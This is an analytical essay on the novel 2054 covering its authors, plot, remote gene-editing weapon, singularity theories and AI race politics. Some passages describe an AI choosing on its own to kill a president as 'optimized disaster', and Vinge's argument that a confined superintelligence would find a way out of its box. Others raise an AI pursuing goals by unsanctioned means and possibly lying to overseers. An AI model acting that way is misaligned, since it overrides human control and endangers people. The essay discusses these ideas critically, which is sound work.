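# The novel 2054 by Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis and its picture of AI power

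## The authors, the trilogy and the story

*2054* (2024), by Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis, is a political thriller about artificial intelligence (AI), an assassination and civil conflict in the United States. Penguin Press released it on 12 March 2024, thirty years to the day before its first chapter takes place. An American president collapses and dies after software remotely alters the cells of his heart. His staff hide what happened, the country splits over it, and several governments race to control the AI breakthrough behind the killing. The novel is the sequel to *2034* (2021) and the second book of a trilogy.

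Ackerman served eight years in the US Marine Corps, fought in Iraq and Afghanistan, and won a Silver Star before becoming a novelist. Stavridis is a retired four-star admiral who commanded NATO forces as Supreme Allied Commander until 2013, then was dean of the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University for five years. They were already friends when they began writing together, as Ackerman had studied at Fletcher and returned as writer in residence under Stavridis. *Novels from Negronis*, a podcast interview from Intercontinental Exchange, the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, recounts how the partnership began. Stavridis had pleaded with his editor at Penguin, Scott Moyers, to let him write a novel, and Moyers told him to stick to nonfiction. Moyers then took Ackerman to lunch. Ackerman and Stavridis tried a single chapter first because Ackerman, who had left the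 Marines as a captain, did not want to argue over wording with a former Supreme Allied Commander.

Stavridis, who had the idea for the trilogy, told Publishers Weekly that it went back close to a decade, to three problems he saw coming in this century: relations between the United States and China, cybersecurity together with AI, and climate. *2034* is about war with China and the accompanying cyberattacks, *2054* is about AI and American democracy, and *2084*, which followed in 2026, is about climate. In *2084*, according to Zacks's *War, Climate, and AI Collide in "2084"*, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil go to war with the United States and China over land to resettle their people, and an AI system plans their campaign.

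The authors' accounts of where the civil conflict in *2054* came from differ slightly. Stavridis told Intercontinental Exchange that it "kind of came along later", and in Military.com's *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb...* (2024) he likewise said that events in the United States led them to add it to a book about AI. Yet in a podcast interview with the journalist Peter Bergen, Audible's *The Man Who Led NATO is Trying to Frighten You*, he listed civil conflict as part of the plan from the beginning. Ackerman thinks they were working out how order breaks down in Washington when a crowd stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021. They would then have been well into the sequel two months before *2034* was published, so his memory may be a little off. Either way, the news of the day shaped much of the book's politics, while the AI comes largely from one book that Stavridis admired, Ray Kurzweil's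 *The Singularity Is Near*.

The war that precedes *2054* begins on 12 March 2034, when American and Chinese ships clash in the South China Sea and a torpedo hits the destroyer *John Paul Jones*. Neither government meant to start a war. Stavridis had in mind 1914, when one assassination brought down four empires. Russia cuts undersea internet cables, the fighting escalates, and both sides use tactical nuclear weapons. China destroys San Diego and Galveston, and the United States destroys Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to the Kirkus Reviews review of *2054*. Millions die in the war, which Caltrider (2023) calls a stalemate in *'2054' Explores America's Precarious Future in a World Dominated By AI*, and India emerges strongest. In the United States, voters desert both old parties. A charismatic independent, Ángel Castro, wins the presidency and founds the American Dream Party, and the remnants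 of the Republicans and Democrats merge to oppose him. When *2054* opens, he has held office for ten years and is in his third term, although the Constitution currently allows a president to be elected only twice.

### Cautionary fiction

Ackerman and Stavridis call the books cautionary fiction, meaning stories that imagine a disaster so that readers will act to avoid it. At a March 2024 book talk, Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), Stavridis contrasted this with predictive fiction and said there was still time to avoid the catastrophes in the series. His models date from the Cold War. He named Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, in which the last survivors of a nuclear war wait in Australia for the fallout to reach them, and Stanley Kubrick's film satire *Dr. Strangelove*, which he called the queen of the genre. He also named Tom Clancy's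 *Red Storm Rising* and Sir John Hackett's *The Third World War*.

The warnings in these works differ. Hackett, a retired British general who had fought at Arnhem in 1944, was arguing for being ready to fight. Ryan (2021), in a review of *2034*, finds Hackett's book clunky as a novel but good on the military technology of the day and on how it might stop a Soviet invasion of Germany. Shute's characters can do nothing to save themselves, and the only lesson for the reader is that nobody should start such a war.

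*2054* is harder to place between those two. Nikolas Gvosdev, one of the hosts at the Carnegie Council, asked whether the novel was meant as advice to avoid certain lines of scientific research altogether. Stavridis compared AI to the printing press and electricity, which did harm and a great deal of good, and said that AI is here and people have to steer it. He told Bergen that the United States has to win the race for AI. So the caution is about how people handle the technology and treat each other while it arrives, not a call to stop building it.

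Stavridis also believes that the method works. He told Bergen that Cold War literature helped the superpowers avoid a third world war, and Ackerman agreed, because both sides had done the work of imagining one. Neither offers evidence beyond the fact that the war did not happen, and both governments had strong reasons for restraint that were unrelated to fiction. The comparison is also weak because Shute's first readers knew what had happened to Hiroshima, while readers of *2054* have to fear a weapon that Ackerman and Stavridis made up.

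Publishers Weekly asked Stavridis about a detail in *2034* that events had overtaken, a one-term presidency for Mike Pence. He answered with the military's distinction between levels of war: the strategic themes have to hold up, the operational ones get some forgiveness, and the tactical examples will be hit or miss. He counted the way AI and biotechnology fit into the rivalry between states among the strategic themes. By that standard, which is reasonable, the central premise of *2054* can be tested even though the book is cautionary.

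Stavridis gave the Carnegie Council three reasons for writing novels when he could have written policy books, of which he has written several. Readers think about an idea more deeply when a character carries it. A novelist is free of footnotes, and of the critic who comes back twenty years later to check them. And a novel finds more readers: he guessed at a thousand for a good policy book, against 300,000 or 400,000 for *2034*. (With Bergen he put the readership of a factual book on war with China at 117. Bergen, who noted that more than 700,000 people had watched a talk by Stavridis on global security, thought that a little low.)

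Without the need for footnotes, Ackerman and Stavridis could also leave out how their technology works, and they did so deliberately. Ackerman compared it to historical fiction, where nobody stops to explain how people baked bread in the 1800s. Stavridis said more frankly that once a writer explains the machinery of the future, readers start to object that no one will be able to do that by 2054. The choice suits a thriller, but it weakens the novel as a warning about a particular technology because it gives readers little basis for deciding how worried to be.

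### How the two wrote it

Stavridis sketched the broad outline and Ackerman did most of the first drafting. They met to plan each chapter in detail, then Ackerman wrote a version with notes on what he hoped Stavridis would fill in. They passed the chapter back and forth until both were satisfied, then started the next. They wanted short books with about five main characters that people could read almost in one sitting. Stavridis partly based one character on himself, the White House chief of staff John "Bunt" Hendrickson, who is also a short admiral with a Fletcher degree and a nickname earned on the softball field.

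Ackerman and Stavridis began the novel before ChatGPT, released by OpenAI in November 2022, made AI a subject of everyday conversation. Ackerman said they did not use it for the writing, but its arrival left them feeling "a little bit vindicated". WIRED serialised excerpts before publication and printed the opening in its March–April 2024 issue as Ackerman's *Death of a President* (2024).

### The singularity and remote gene editing

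The plot depends on two ideas, one borrowed and one invented. The borrowed idea is the singularity, which in the novel is the point at which human and machine intelligence merge and knowledge grows explosively. Ackerman and Stavridis took it from the futurist and inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book also supplies their epigraph. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) starts from the claim that technological change is accelerating, so that growth looks negligible for a long time and then overwhelms everyone who was not tracking it. Many people use the word more narrowly, to mean that machines overtake human intelligence and then improve beyond anyone's control. Bergen explained it that way to his listeners, and traced its wide circulation to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in the 1990s. When Stavridis defines the term, he nearly always talks about the merger of biology with computing.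 The difference matters for the story because the novel's weapon works inside a human body, whereas a machine could run out of control without merging with anybody.

The novel's invented technology is remote gene editing, which uses software to change a living person's cells from a distance. Investors want it for medicine. A government could make a whole population resistant to a plague with something as simple as a software update. At the start of the book, the experts believe nobody has made it work yet.

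### The plot

The first chapter cuts between three places in the minutes after noon on 12 March 2054. Sandy Chowdhury, a White House official in *2034* and now a billionaire with a failing heart, is flying home to the United States to retire. He has just handed his private equity firm, the Tandava Group, to his daughter Ashni. In the White House, Hendrickson is reprimanding Major Julia Hunt, a Marine on his staff and his goddaughter, for giving a senator an intelligence assessment of remote gene editing. Julia lost her parents in the bombing of San Diego, and Sarah Hunt, the American naval officer who launched the nuclear strikes that ended the war, adopted her when she was nine.

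That senator is Nat Shriver, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee and a rising figure in the opposition. He has spent the past hour in a Virginia hotel with Lily Bao, an investor who used to manage companies for Tandava, several of which had worked on remote gene editing. Before they got into bed, he asked her whether she had ever come across anyone doing such work. Lily's father was the Chinese admiral Lin Bao, a central character in *2034*. Some reviewers have confused these relationships. The review blog Mal Warwick on Books calls Lily "Iris" and says she is Chowdhury's girlfriend.

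All of them have the news on, or soon turn to it. President Castro is in San Diego to mark the twentieth anniversary of the clash that began the war. He is about to make an announcement, which Chowdhury expects to be a run for a fourth term, when he starts to cough. His face reddens and he topples from the dais, clutching his chest.

President Castro's doctor reports a near-catastrophic heart attack. Within about an hour, the press secretary, Karen Slake, has staff doctoring the footage so that the public will see him merely stumble. Hendrickson asks what happens if Castro dies and people discover that she has been feeding them a story. Slake replies that they will tell another story.

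Castro does die soon afterwards, and the deception comes out. Publishers Weekly's review of *2054* (2023) describes a mysterious growth on his heart, which leads people in the technology business to suspect that someone has made remote gene editing work. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, describes an intensely partisan investigation in his review of *2054*. Castro's supporters, the Dreamers, and opponents, the Truthers, hold incompatible beliefs about how he died, and they take the quarrel into the streets. Votel liked the book's allegory about the future of the country best.

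Meanwhile the people who suspect the truth go looking for Kurzweil, whom the authors made a character in the novel. According to the publisher's synopsis on Elliot Ackerman's page for *2054*, Kurzweil was last known to be at an outpost in the Amazon rainforest. He would be 106. Warwick writes that the White House sends Julia Hunt to find him, but Warwick is unreliable on names and jobs, so this detail may be wrong. Another main character, the Japanese American scientist B.T., is a keen gambler, and his habit takes the story into casinos.

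In Washington the crisis leads to attempted coups. According to Caltrider, American commanders have to decide whether to join them or put them down, and the Marines of the barracks in the capital play a significant part. Julia Hunt once served at that barracks, and broke a colonel's jaw with a beer mug after he made a lecherous remark. Publishers Weekly's reviewer describes the country as on the edge of civil war, while Votel and the publisher's synopsis describe it as falling into one.

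No reviewer reveals the ending. Votel promises an explosive finish and a conclusion that rests on whether individuals do the right thing, while the Kirkus reviewer found the ending anticlimactic. Warwick finished the book still unsure whether a human being or a machine had killed the president. The third novel, *2084*, settles a few points. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Julia Hunt is alive thirty years later, out of the Marines and working as a diplomatic envoy. Another main character, the crisis manager Jake Shriver, feels divided between his American and Chinese heritage, which suggests that Lily Bao and the senator had a child. The United States still exists, but civil unrest has led Florida to secede.

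## The assassination and the singularity

The novel begins three years before the president's death, with a prologue called "Sentience". Its heading gives a time, 03:17 on 5 March 2051, and an internet address in place of a location. The address cannot exist, because two of its four numbers are above 255, the highest the format allows. Presumably Ackerman and Stavridis wanted one that belonged to nobody. The rest of the prologue is a page and a half of fragments separated by slashes and mathematical symbols. They are the thoughts of something that has just become aware of itself.

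The passage starts with a beam of light that opens, closes and reopens. Its narrator tries out pronouns, then the words human and machine, and takes in trillions of facts in an instant. It runs through possible outcomes and settles on a mission, to avoid disaster, which the next fragment turns into "optimized disaster". Then it looks for one particular human being, gets inside, alters the structure of the cells and speeds up their growth until it is instantaneous. It builds a mass, shifts it slightly and waits for the moment of maximum impact, when there is a crowd. It stops the flow, presumably of blood, and the person dies. It withdraws to the next of infinitely many options, calls the whole thing "simply common sense" and ends with an instruction to repeat.

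The prologue names nobody, and its date makes the events hard to interpret, because it is set in March 2051, three years before Castro dies. The intelligence may have planted something in his heart and left it there until he addressed a crowd in San Diego, but that fits badly with the instantaneous growth the prologue describes. It seems more likely that the intelligence is trying out the killing in advance, as a chess program plays through a line before moving. That would explain the survey of outcomes, the next option and the order to repeat. Castro's actual death is also less tidy than the one in the prologue. He falls from the dais at about 12:18, and an hour later his physician still reports him stable. On either reading, the intelligence had worked out how to kill a person this way three years before the White House was arguing over a report on whether anyone could.

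### The evidence

The characters start with that report, a CIA assessment titled "Advances in Remote Gene Editing Among State and Non-State Actors". Hendrickson is furious that it ever left the agency's headquarters. He calls the intelligence "single-source", meaning that nothing independent confirms it, and worries that Senator Shriver will leak it without mentioning this weakness. By the time he says this, the president has already collapsed on the screen behind him, and the doubtful report is about to become the best lead available. This is awkward for Shriver, who had talked a White House staffer into giving him a paper on the likely murder weapon and then asked an investor about it within the hour before the collapse. Nothing in the opening chapter suggests that Shriver killed the president, but a Dreamer who learned of that conversation would need hardly any more evidence to blame him.

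Lily Bao answers him that a few people had come close but nobody she knew of had succeeded. This narrows the possibilities a little. Either one of those few finished the work in secret, or the breakthrough came from outside the industry.

The next piece of evidence is the president's body, which reviewers describe differently. Publishers Weekly's review describes a growth on the heart. Mal Warwick on Books describes a postmortem in which the whole heart is hugely enlarged and barely recognisable as the president's. Kirkus Reviews (2024) asks whether a sequence of computer code inflamed his aorta. The growth is closest to the mass in the prologue. The president was physically fit and had no history of heart trouble. Investigators can tell from the abnormality that something changed his cells, but not where the attack came from, as they might from the path of a bullet.

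To do that, they need someone who understands the technology, and their search leads them to Ray Kurzweil. According to Warwick, everyone Julia Hunt asks tells her that Kurzweil, now 106, holds the key, and he has been in hiding for years as the singularity approached. Stavridis told WIRED that he had wanted Kurzweil as a character from the beginning, "off stage of course". In the novel's epigraph, Kurzweil treats the limits of computation as a question about the destiny of civilisation. Stavridis described it as a homage in Publishers Weekly's *Very Dark Scenarios*.

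Kurzweil's age in the novel is also a compliment to him. He has long argued that people who stay alive until medicine advances far enough may live indefinitely, and in the novel he seems to be doing that. But the characters go to him as the expert, as they would in a detective story, and this biases the argument because the plot works only if his own forecast is true.

### Who or what killed the president

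When WIRED asked for hints about the second half of the book, Ackerman said readers would be surprised by "who (or what)" was behind the assassination. He also raised the question of who or what might have killed the president with the Carnegie Council, and in NPR's *In new novel '2054', technology is advancing* he distinguished who did it from what did it. Stavridis was less careful, saying in Tufts Now's *It's 2054, and Civil War Seems Near* that the singularity "just killed a president, perhaps, we don't really know". The book contains evidence for three possible explanations: somebody used an AI as a weapon, an AI acted for its own reasons, or the killer is a mind that is part human and part machine.

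Ackerman usually talks as though someone is wielding the weapon. He compares the novel to *Julius Caesar*, and told WIRED that its Brutus carries something as sinister as a dagger. The title of the CIA assessment likewise implies that states or other groups would develop the technology. Military.com, in *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb*, reported that Ackerman and Stavridis compare the race to reach the singularity with the wartime effort to build the first atomic bomb. A bomb does not choose its target, so if the AI is like the bomb, then whoever launched the software is the murderer and the book is a conventional whodunit. But the prologue contains no such person. Nobody gives an order, and the mission simply appears as something that must be done.

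The prologue is the best evidence that the AI acted alone. The AI picks its own target and method, and it waits for a crowd, though it could stop a man's heart without one, because it wants to affect the people watching. It may even have a political argument. The novel's second chapter is called "Common Sense", like the pamphlet in which Thomas Paine urged Americans in 1776 to be rid of their king. Castro is a plausible target for such a pamphlet because, in the excerpt that Ackerman published in WIRED, he has written a decade of one-party rule into the electoral laws. The shared title could be a coincidence, but Ackerman and Stavridis give a character Tocqueville to read, so they probably know Paine too.

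There is just as much evidence for a merged mind. The intelligence in the prologue goes through the pronouns she, he, it and they without choosing one, then settles on the word "singular". Publishers Weekly's review quotes the novel on human and machine merging "into a single consciousness". In the first chapter, Ashni Chowdhury tells her father to stop fussing about implants, since microchips and molecules are all the same. Ackerman used nearly those words to define the singularity at the Carnegie Council. Explaining the weapon to NPR, Stavridis imagined that "someone was able to remotely insert itself" into the body's renewal of its cells, though the shift from a person to a thing was probably a slip of the tongue. Still, a merged killer best fits both the talk of Brutus and the prologue, and it would explain why Warwick could not tell whether a human or a machine was responsible.

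The answer matters because Ackerman hoped readers would finish the book asking whether political violence, such as the assassination of a president, is ever appropriate. Shakespeare's Brutus, who has no personal grievance, kills Caesar for what he might become once crowned. He forecasts badly, since the murder brings on a civil war. Castro dies before he can announce what was probably a run for a fourth term, so he too may have been killed for what he was about to do. A human assassin would have Brutus's excuse that nobody can see the future, but an intelligence that had surveyed every outcome would not. If it foresaw fighting in the streets and killed him anyway, it must have judged the fighting less harmful than whatever Castro would have done, and "optimized disaster" would describe the result exactly. That is a harder problem than whether one may kill a tyrant, because nobody else in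 the country could check the intelligence's judgment.

### Two ideas of the singularity

The idea of a machine that escapes human control is older than the current meaning of the word "singularity". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, he wrote, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

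In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge defined the singularity as the point when superhuman intelligence arrives, after which the old rules no longer apply and people can neither predict nor control events. He argued that a superhuman machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

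Vinge spends most of his argument on why the obvious precautions would fail. Against locking the machine up and only reading its advice, he asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to open the door. Building strict rules into the machine's mind would make it less capable, so competitors would build one without them. Competition would also defeat laws against building such machines, since a ban would only ensure that somebody else built one first. This last step is the weakest because it assumes that rivals can never agree on limits or check that the others are keeping them, which states have sometimes managed with other weapons.

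Vinge also considered merger, listing close links between people and computers as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence. He thought this route was probably easier than building a mind from scratch and had hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the paper he was not sure. Enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite, and millions of years of evolution have taught humans to compete to the death. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

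Kurzweil is much more optimistic about the same route. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he expects that around 2045 people will use brain-computer interfaces to add layers of virtual neurons, held in the cloud, to the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* quotes him putting the gain at "many millions-fold". In Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he says the AIs "will become part of us", which would leave no separate group of humans for AI to turn against.

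The cleverest part of the premise is the security flaw that Ackerman and Stavridis found in the merger of humans and machines. According to the Cato Institute's review of the same book, Kurzweil's merged humanity has access to its own "source code". A body that accepts software updates will also accept malicious ones, which somebody else may write. The assassination follows directly from the promise of curing a population with an update. A story based on Vinge's singularity would not need this kind of weapon, because his machine could do damage through computers and the people who use them.

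The merger also lets Ackerman and Stavridis keep a human cast, though it makes the novel somewhat inconsistent. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that humanity is "changeless", the control in the experiment that runs through all three novels. But Kurzweil claims that people are about to change into something else, and Ackerman told NPR that the scientist B.T. regards the capacity for change as the core of being human. Daily life in the novel fits the changeless view better, since almost nobody has merged with machines on the scale Kurzweil predicted. Nine years after his date for the singularity, people see their news on a display that comes from a bracelet, or from a chip in the wrist if they are young and fashionable, and the White House chief of staff trusts an old-fashioned telephone.

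The novel leaves out most of what worried Vinge. If the killer is a separate AI, the reader wants to know where its mission came from. Somebody may have told it to avoid disaster without imagining that it would kill a head of state to do so. People have long feared that a powerful AI might pursue the goal it was given by means its makers would never have allowed. The reader also wants to know whether anyone could have noticed or switched it off in the three years between the prologue and the death, and whether it would have lied to them. Developers of a separate system can at least try to answer such questions by restricting its access or watching what it does. Once the machine is partly a person, switching it off may mean killing someone, and its motives become a matter of character. Vinge anticipated this. He thought that our ideas of good and evil assume isolated minds and would not fit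 minds that can copy themselves and merge. The novel's race for the technology also depends on an assumption he rejected, that a superhuman mind will go on serving the country that got it first.

The date now looks late, at least for the machine half of the merger. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are on text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. OpenAI thought it conceivable that AI would bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the same data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). It calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although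 standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Good had in mind an AI that speeds up the making of better AI. If it comes in 2027, it will fall inside Vinge's window, before anyone's neocortex is connected to the cloud. On that path, something like the intelligence in the prologue would arrive long before 2051, and it would be separate from people.

### Whether software could do it

Stavridis explained the weapon to NPR by saying that the body constantly replaces its cells, so anyone who could intervene in that process from a distance could change the body very quickly. The heart is a poor target for this because adults replace about one per cent of their heart muscle cells a year, or less, which is one reason hearts heal so badly after a heart attack.

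Growth takes time as well. A gram of tissue contains very roughly a billion cells, and a single altered cell must double thirty times to produce that many. Fast-growing human cells take about a day to double, so growing a gram would take about a month. Altering a million cells at once would cut that to about ten days. Growth still could not be instantaneous, because cells have to build themselves from material carried by the blood.

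The larger obstacle is delivery. A gene editor such as CRISPR consists of a protein that cuts or alters DNA and a strand of RNA that guides it to the right place. The editor has to get inside the cell, and a signal cannot carry it there. Doctors either take cells out of the patient, edit them and put them back, or send the editor into the body in a harmless virus or a tiny fatty particle. Researchers can switch on some editors from outside with light or focused ultrasound, but only in cells that already contain components built to respond, so software could at most trigger something that somebody had already put into the president.

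That would have been easy to write. An injection or an implant before the speech would do, and the opening chapter has a suitable device. While Castro is sweating on the dais, so is Chowdhury on his plane, until a serotonin dispenser that a cardiologist in New Delhi put into his wrist calms him. Attacks on medical implants are a real concern. As vice president, Dick Cheney had his doctors disable the wireless function of his implanted defibrillator for fear of assassination.

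Ackerman and Stavridis kept Kurzweil's idea of remote gene editing but left out the hardware that would receive the edits. Ackerman told WIRED that remote gene editing was among the concepts in *The Singularity Is Near*. In that book, Kurzweil proposed replacing the nucleus of a cell with a tiny computer that could block viruses and let people reprogram their genes. Nautilus describes his more recent hopes for nanobots that repair the body from within.

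Warwick knew that scientists can already carry out CRISPR techniques remotely, in a sense, inside a laboratory. But the novel's version works over great distances, and he could establish only that it came out of the singularity. He thought the story was still good, but that this vagueness weakened it.

Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that explanations of technology distract the reader and invite quibbles about what will be possible by 2054. He and Ackerman had discussed filling the book with futuristic detail, as in *The Jetsons*, but decided against it. His model was Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, a novel about an artificial companion in a world not very different from ours. The example may be better than he realised, because parents in that book have their children genetically edited and Ishiguro never says how. But Klara, the companion, narrates, so the reader always knows what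 she wants, and no character has to find out how the editing works. *2054* opens with a murder. In a murder mystery, the method is how one rules out suspects, and anybody could have used a weapon that works from anywhere by no known means.

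## The race between states and the breakdown at home

If anybody could have used the weapon, every government trying to build it is a suspect, and in *2054* these include some that few readers would expect. Tatiana Serafin, one of the hosts at the Carnegie Council, asked how Japan, Brazil and Nigeria had moved to the centre of the story. Ackerman said that he and Stavridis had followed demographic trends. Stavridis added that this explained only Brazil and Nigeria, which rise because of their populations. Japan's population is falling, but the country rises anyway because it plans so carefully for robots and AI to replace the missing workers. He did not expect Europe or Russia to manage the same, and he doubted that the United States would.

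The forecast is sound for Nigeria, which the United Nations expects to have about 375 million people in 2054, nearly as many as the United States. Brazil is an odder choice, because its birth rate is already well below replacement and its population will probably be shrinking by then. Population is also a strange thing to count in this race. If the prize is an intelligence that multiplies knowledge by itself, a country hardly needs young workers to win it, and Japan is a contender because it has learned to do without them. India has the largest population and also came out of the war of 2034 strongest. *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb*, in Military.com, counts India among the competitors, but a reader on Goodreads found no sign of the country beyond the Chowdhury family, and no explanation of how Nigeria became so important.

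Companies do much of the work. The Tandava Group, which Stavridis described to Intercontinental Exchange as the largest private equity firm in the world, manages hundreds of billions of dollars. Private equity firms buy businesses, reorganise them and sell them, and Tandava owns so many that Chowdhury's farewell tour of their headquarters, from New Delhi to São Paulo, takes nearly a month. In Hinduism, the tandava is a ritual dance of creation and destruction, which Ackerman thought was a fair description of how the firm operates. Stavridis is himself a partner at the Carlyle Group, one of the largest real private equity firms.

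Serafin said her students felt that billionaires and TikTok were driving events, and asked why governments were still in charge in the novel. Ackerman replied that governments act as a propellant, picking the technologies they think are worth betting on and pushing them forward, while firms such as Tandava develop them. Once the stakes are high enough, he thought, development becomes a race between nations. But a government that paid for a breakthrough at Tandava would have trouble keeping it at home. The firm's founder left the United States after the war, its companies are scattered, and its managers leave, as Lily Bao did, knowing which scientists have come close to a breakthrough.

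### Why the first to arrive is supposed to win

Ackerman's explanation of the race starts from exponential growth. He told the Carnegie Council that a technology such as quantum computing could at some point let a country add enormously to its knowledge in a short time. The first country to reach that point would have a vast advantage over all the others. He concluded that the contest is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and that this makes it a matter for great powers.

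Exponential growth alone is a weak reason to expect an unbeatable lead. Suppose a country's knowledge doubles every year once it arrives, and Japan arrives a year before Nigeria. When Nigeria arrives, Japan has twice as much knowledge. Ten years later, each country's knowledge has grown about a thousandfold, and Japan still has twice as much. The absolute gap is now huge, but Nigeria is still one year behind. For Japan to pull away, its growth rate would have to keep rising, as I. J. Good expected of machines that design better machines, or it would have to stop Nigeria from arriving at all.

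Even a growing lead in AI is decisive only if it lasts long enough to use, if rivals are slow to copy the method, and if knowing more lets a government make its rivals do things they would not otherwise do. A year's head start helps little if a spy can steal the method in a month.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a single authority at the highest level that can solve all the world's major coordination problems. If someone owned it, they would have won every race at once. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) took the idea to military readers and pointed out that a superintelligent singleton might end war, or set off a catastrophic war between those who had one and those still trying to build one. He also thought that the path from the machine's arrival to its full control needed much more study. Ackerman skips that path, which is the dangerous part,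 because a government that believed his argument and saw a rival about to arrive would have a strong reason to attack first.

### The atomic bomb

Stavridis prefers to argue from history. He told Bergen, in the Audible interview, that the race for AI resembled the race for the nuclear weapon. He said the United States was still ahead, but its lead over China was shrinking because China was putting in far more resources. He worried most about losing that race at about the time quantum computers arrived, when American systems would be completely vulnerable. *Oppenheimer* won the best-picture Oscar two days before *2054* came out, and Stavridis told Military.com that Americans were watching a film about the dawn of the nuclear age while they stood at the dawn of another.

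The atomic bomb is a good test of the first-arrival argument, since few inventions have given one country so clear a lead. The American monopoly lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949. It ended so soon partly because Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on the design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. The monopoly did not stop Stalin from tightening his hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and little desire for another war. The wartime race had also rested on American and British scientists' mistaken fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators knew that the Germans were not close to building one, but almost everyone at Los Alamos kept working.

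Remote gene editing looks even harder to turn into power. It can kill a president without leaving evidence of who did it, but that secrecy makes it a poor tool for coercion. A government cannot threaten anyone with a weapon it refuses to admit it has, and if it does admit to having the weapon, the Americans will know whom to retaliate against.

The third novel, *2084*, suggests that if any country reached the singularity first, it did not gain a lasting lead. According to Publishers Weekly's review, India and Japan fill a vacuum left by the United States and China. Japan might owe some of its position to the race, but the reviewer attributes the vacuum to unrest in the United States and the long-term effects of China's limits on births. Nigeria and Brazil, both contenders in *2054*, are at war over land in *2084*.

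Ackerman and Stavridis mention no attempt by the rival governments to agree on limits in their interviews, and neither do the reviewers. That would be consistent with a zero-sum contest, because two sides whose interests are exactly opposed have nothing to negotiate. But *2034* is about a war that both sides lost. The real nuclear rivals shared an interest in avoiding such a war, and that was enough for them to ban atmospheric tests in 1963 and cap some of their missiles in 1972.

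By late 2026 the real competition looks rather different from the one in the book. Private companies lead it, most of them American, with Chinese companies not far behind, and none of the novel's three rising powers is near the front. Several of the Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. This makes it hard to count on rivals being slow to copy, since they can get these models without a spy like Klaus Fuchs.

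Some of the people in the race have also proposed rules for it. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), published ten months before the novel, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI's capability grows each year. They thought the most powerful systems would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. One company's proposal is far from an agreement, and governments would probably have to enforce one. But there would be no reason to propose shared limits if the competitors shared no risks.

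### The cover-up

The race gives Castro's government an excuse for secrecy at home. Caltrider describes a president who cites national security to expand his own powers. Hendrickson complains that a senator has read the gene-editing report, even though the senator had every right to read it. The cover-up of the president's collapse comes from the same habits, and Ackerman and Stavridis narrate it almost minute by minute.

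Castro falls at about 12:18, during a live broadcast. By 12:57, hastily assembled experts on the news are blaming exhaustion and praising him for working so hard. He has in fact had a major health crisis, but only a few notorious Truthers on social media say so.

Karen Slake, the secretary of press, is in charge of changing what people saw. Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that he and Ackerman chose her title to put her on a level with the secretary of defense. She runs the recently created Department of Press and is the only cabinet-level official with an office in the West Wing. By 13:22 her staff have pulled the footage and are cutting and digitally altering it, then feeding the result to social networks and the older news organisations. Their algorithms are already burying any report of a medical emergency. Slake expects that within a few hours, with help from some loyal evening news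 anchors, she will have reduced the event to a president stumbling after a rousing speech.

She also wants a different story on the news, so she has asked Homeland Security for any interesting detentions at the border. Stories about terrorism and crime by immigrants reliably distract people. Chowdhury's plane has just landed in New York, where the VIP terminal has suddenly closed, so he rides the moving walkway through the ordinary one. Stavridis called this walkway one of the fun inventions in the book, since travellers can leave the airport without showing anyone a passport. The screens that scan Chowdhury's face also play the news, and an armed agent orders him to keep his eyes on them. Four minutes after Slake's conversation with Hendrickson begins, another agent pulls him off the walkway. As the door of the interrogation room shuts, he hears an anchor discussing a rise in security incidents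 at the border.

The distraction is the cleverest part of the chapter because agents really are detaining people, and Slake only has to make that sound important. It may also be a blunder, because the man in the interrogation room built the firm whose companies were working on remote gene editing, so he is one of the few people who could help explain what has happened to the president.

The plan depends on Castro recovering. When he dies, the administration reluctantly announces his death, according to the publisher's synopsis, and the conspiracy theories multiply. By then the government has lost its credibility by telling a small lie, that he stumbled, and people would not believe it if it told the truth. Software may have killed him by altering his heart, which sounds wilder than most of the theories. People who believed the Truthers about the collapse now have a good reason to believe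 them about everything else.

### Dreamers and Truthers

The two camps existed before they began arguing over the president's death. Ackerman explained the Truthers to Intercontinental Exchange using the horseshoe theory of politics, which holds that the far left and far right bend round until they nearly meet. The remaining Republicans and Democrats, whose one common interest was survival, merged into a single party. Ackerman cited the twentieth-century Democratic Party as a precedent because it included both northern progressives and southern segregationists. The merged party's official name, Democratic-Republican, was also the name of Thomas Jefferson's party.

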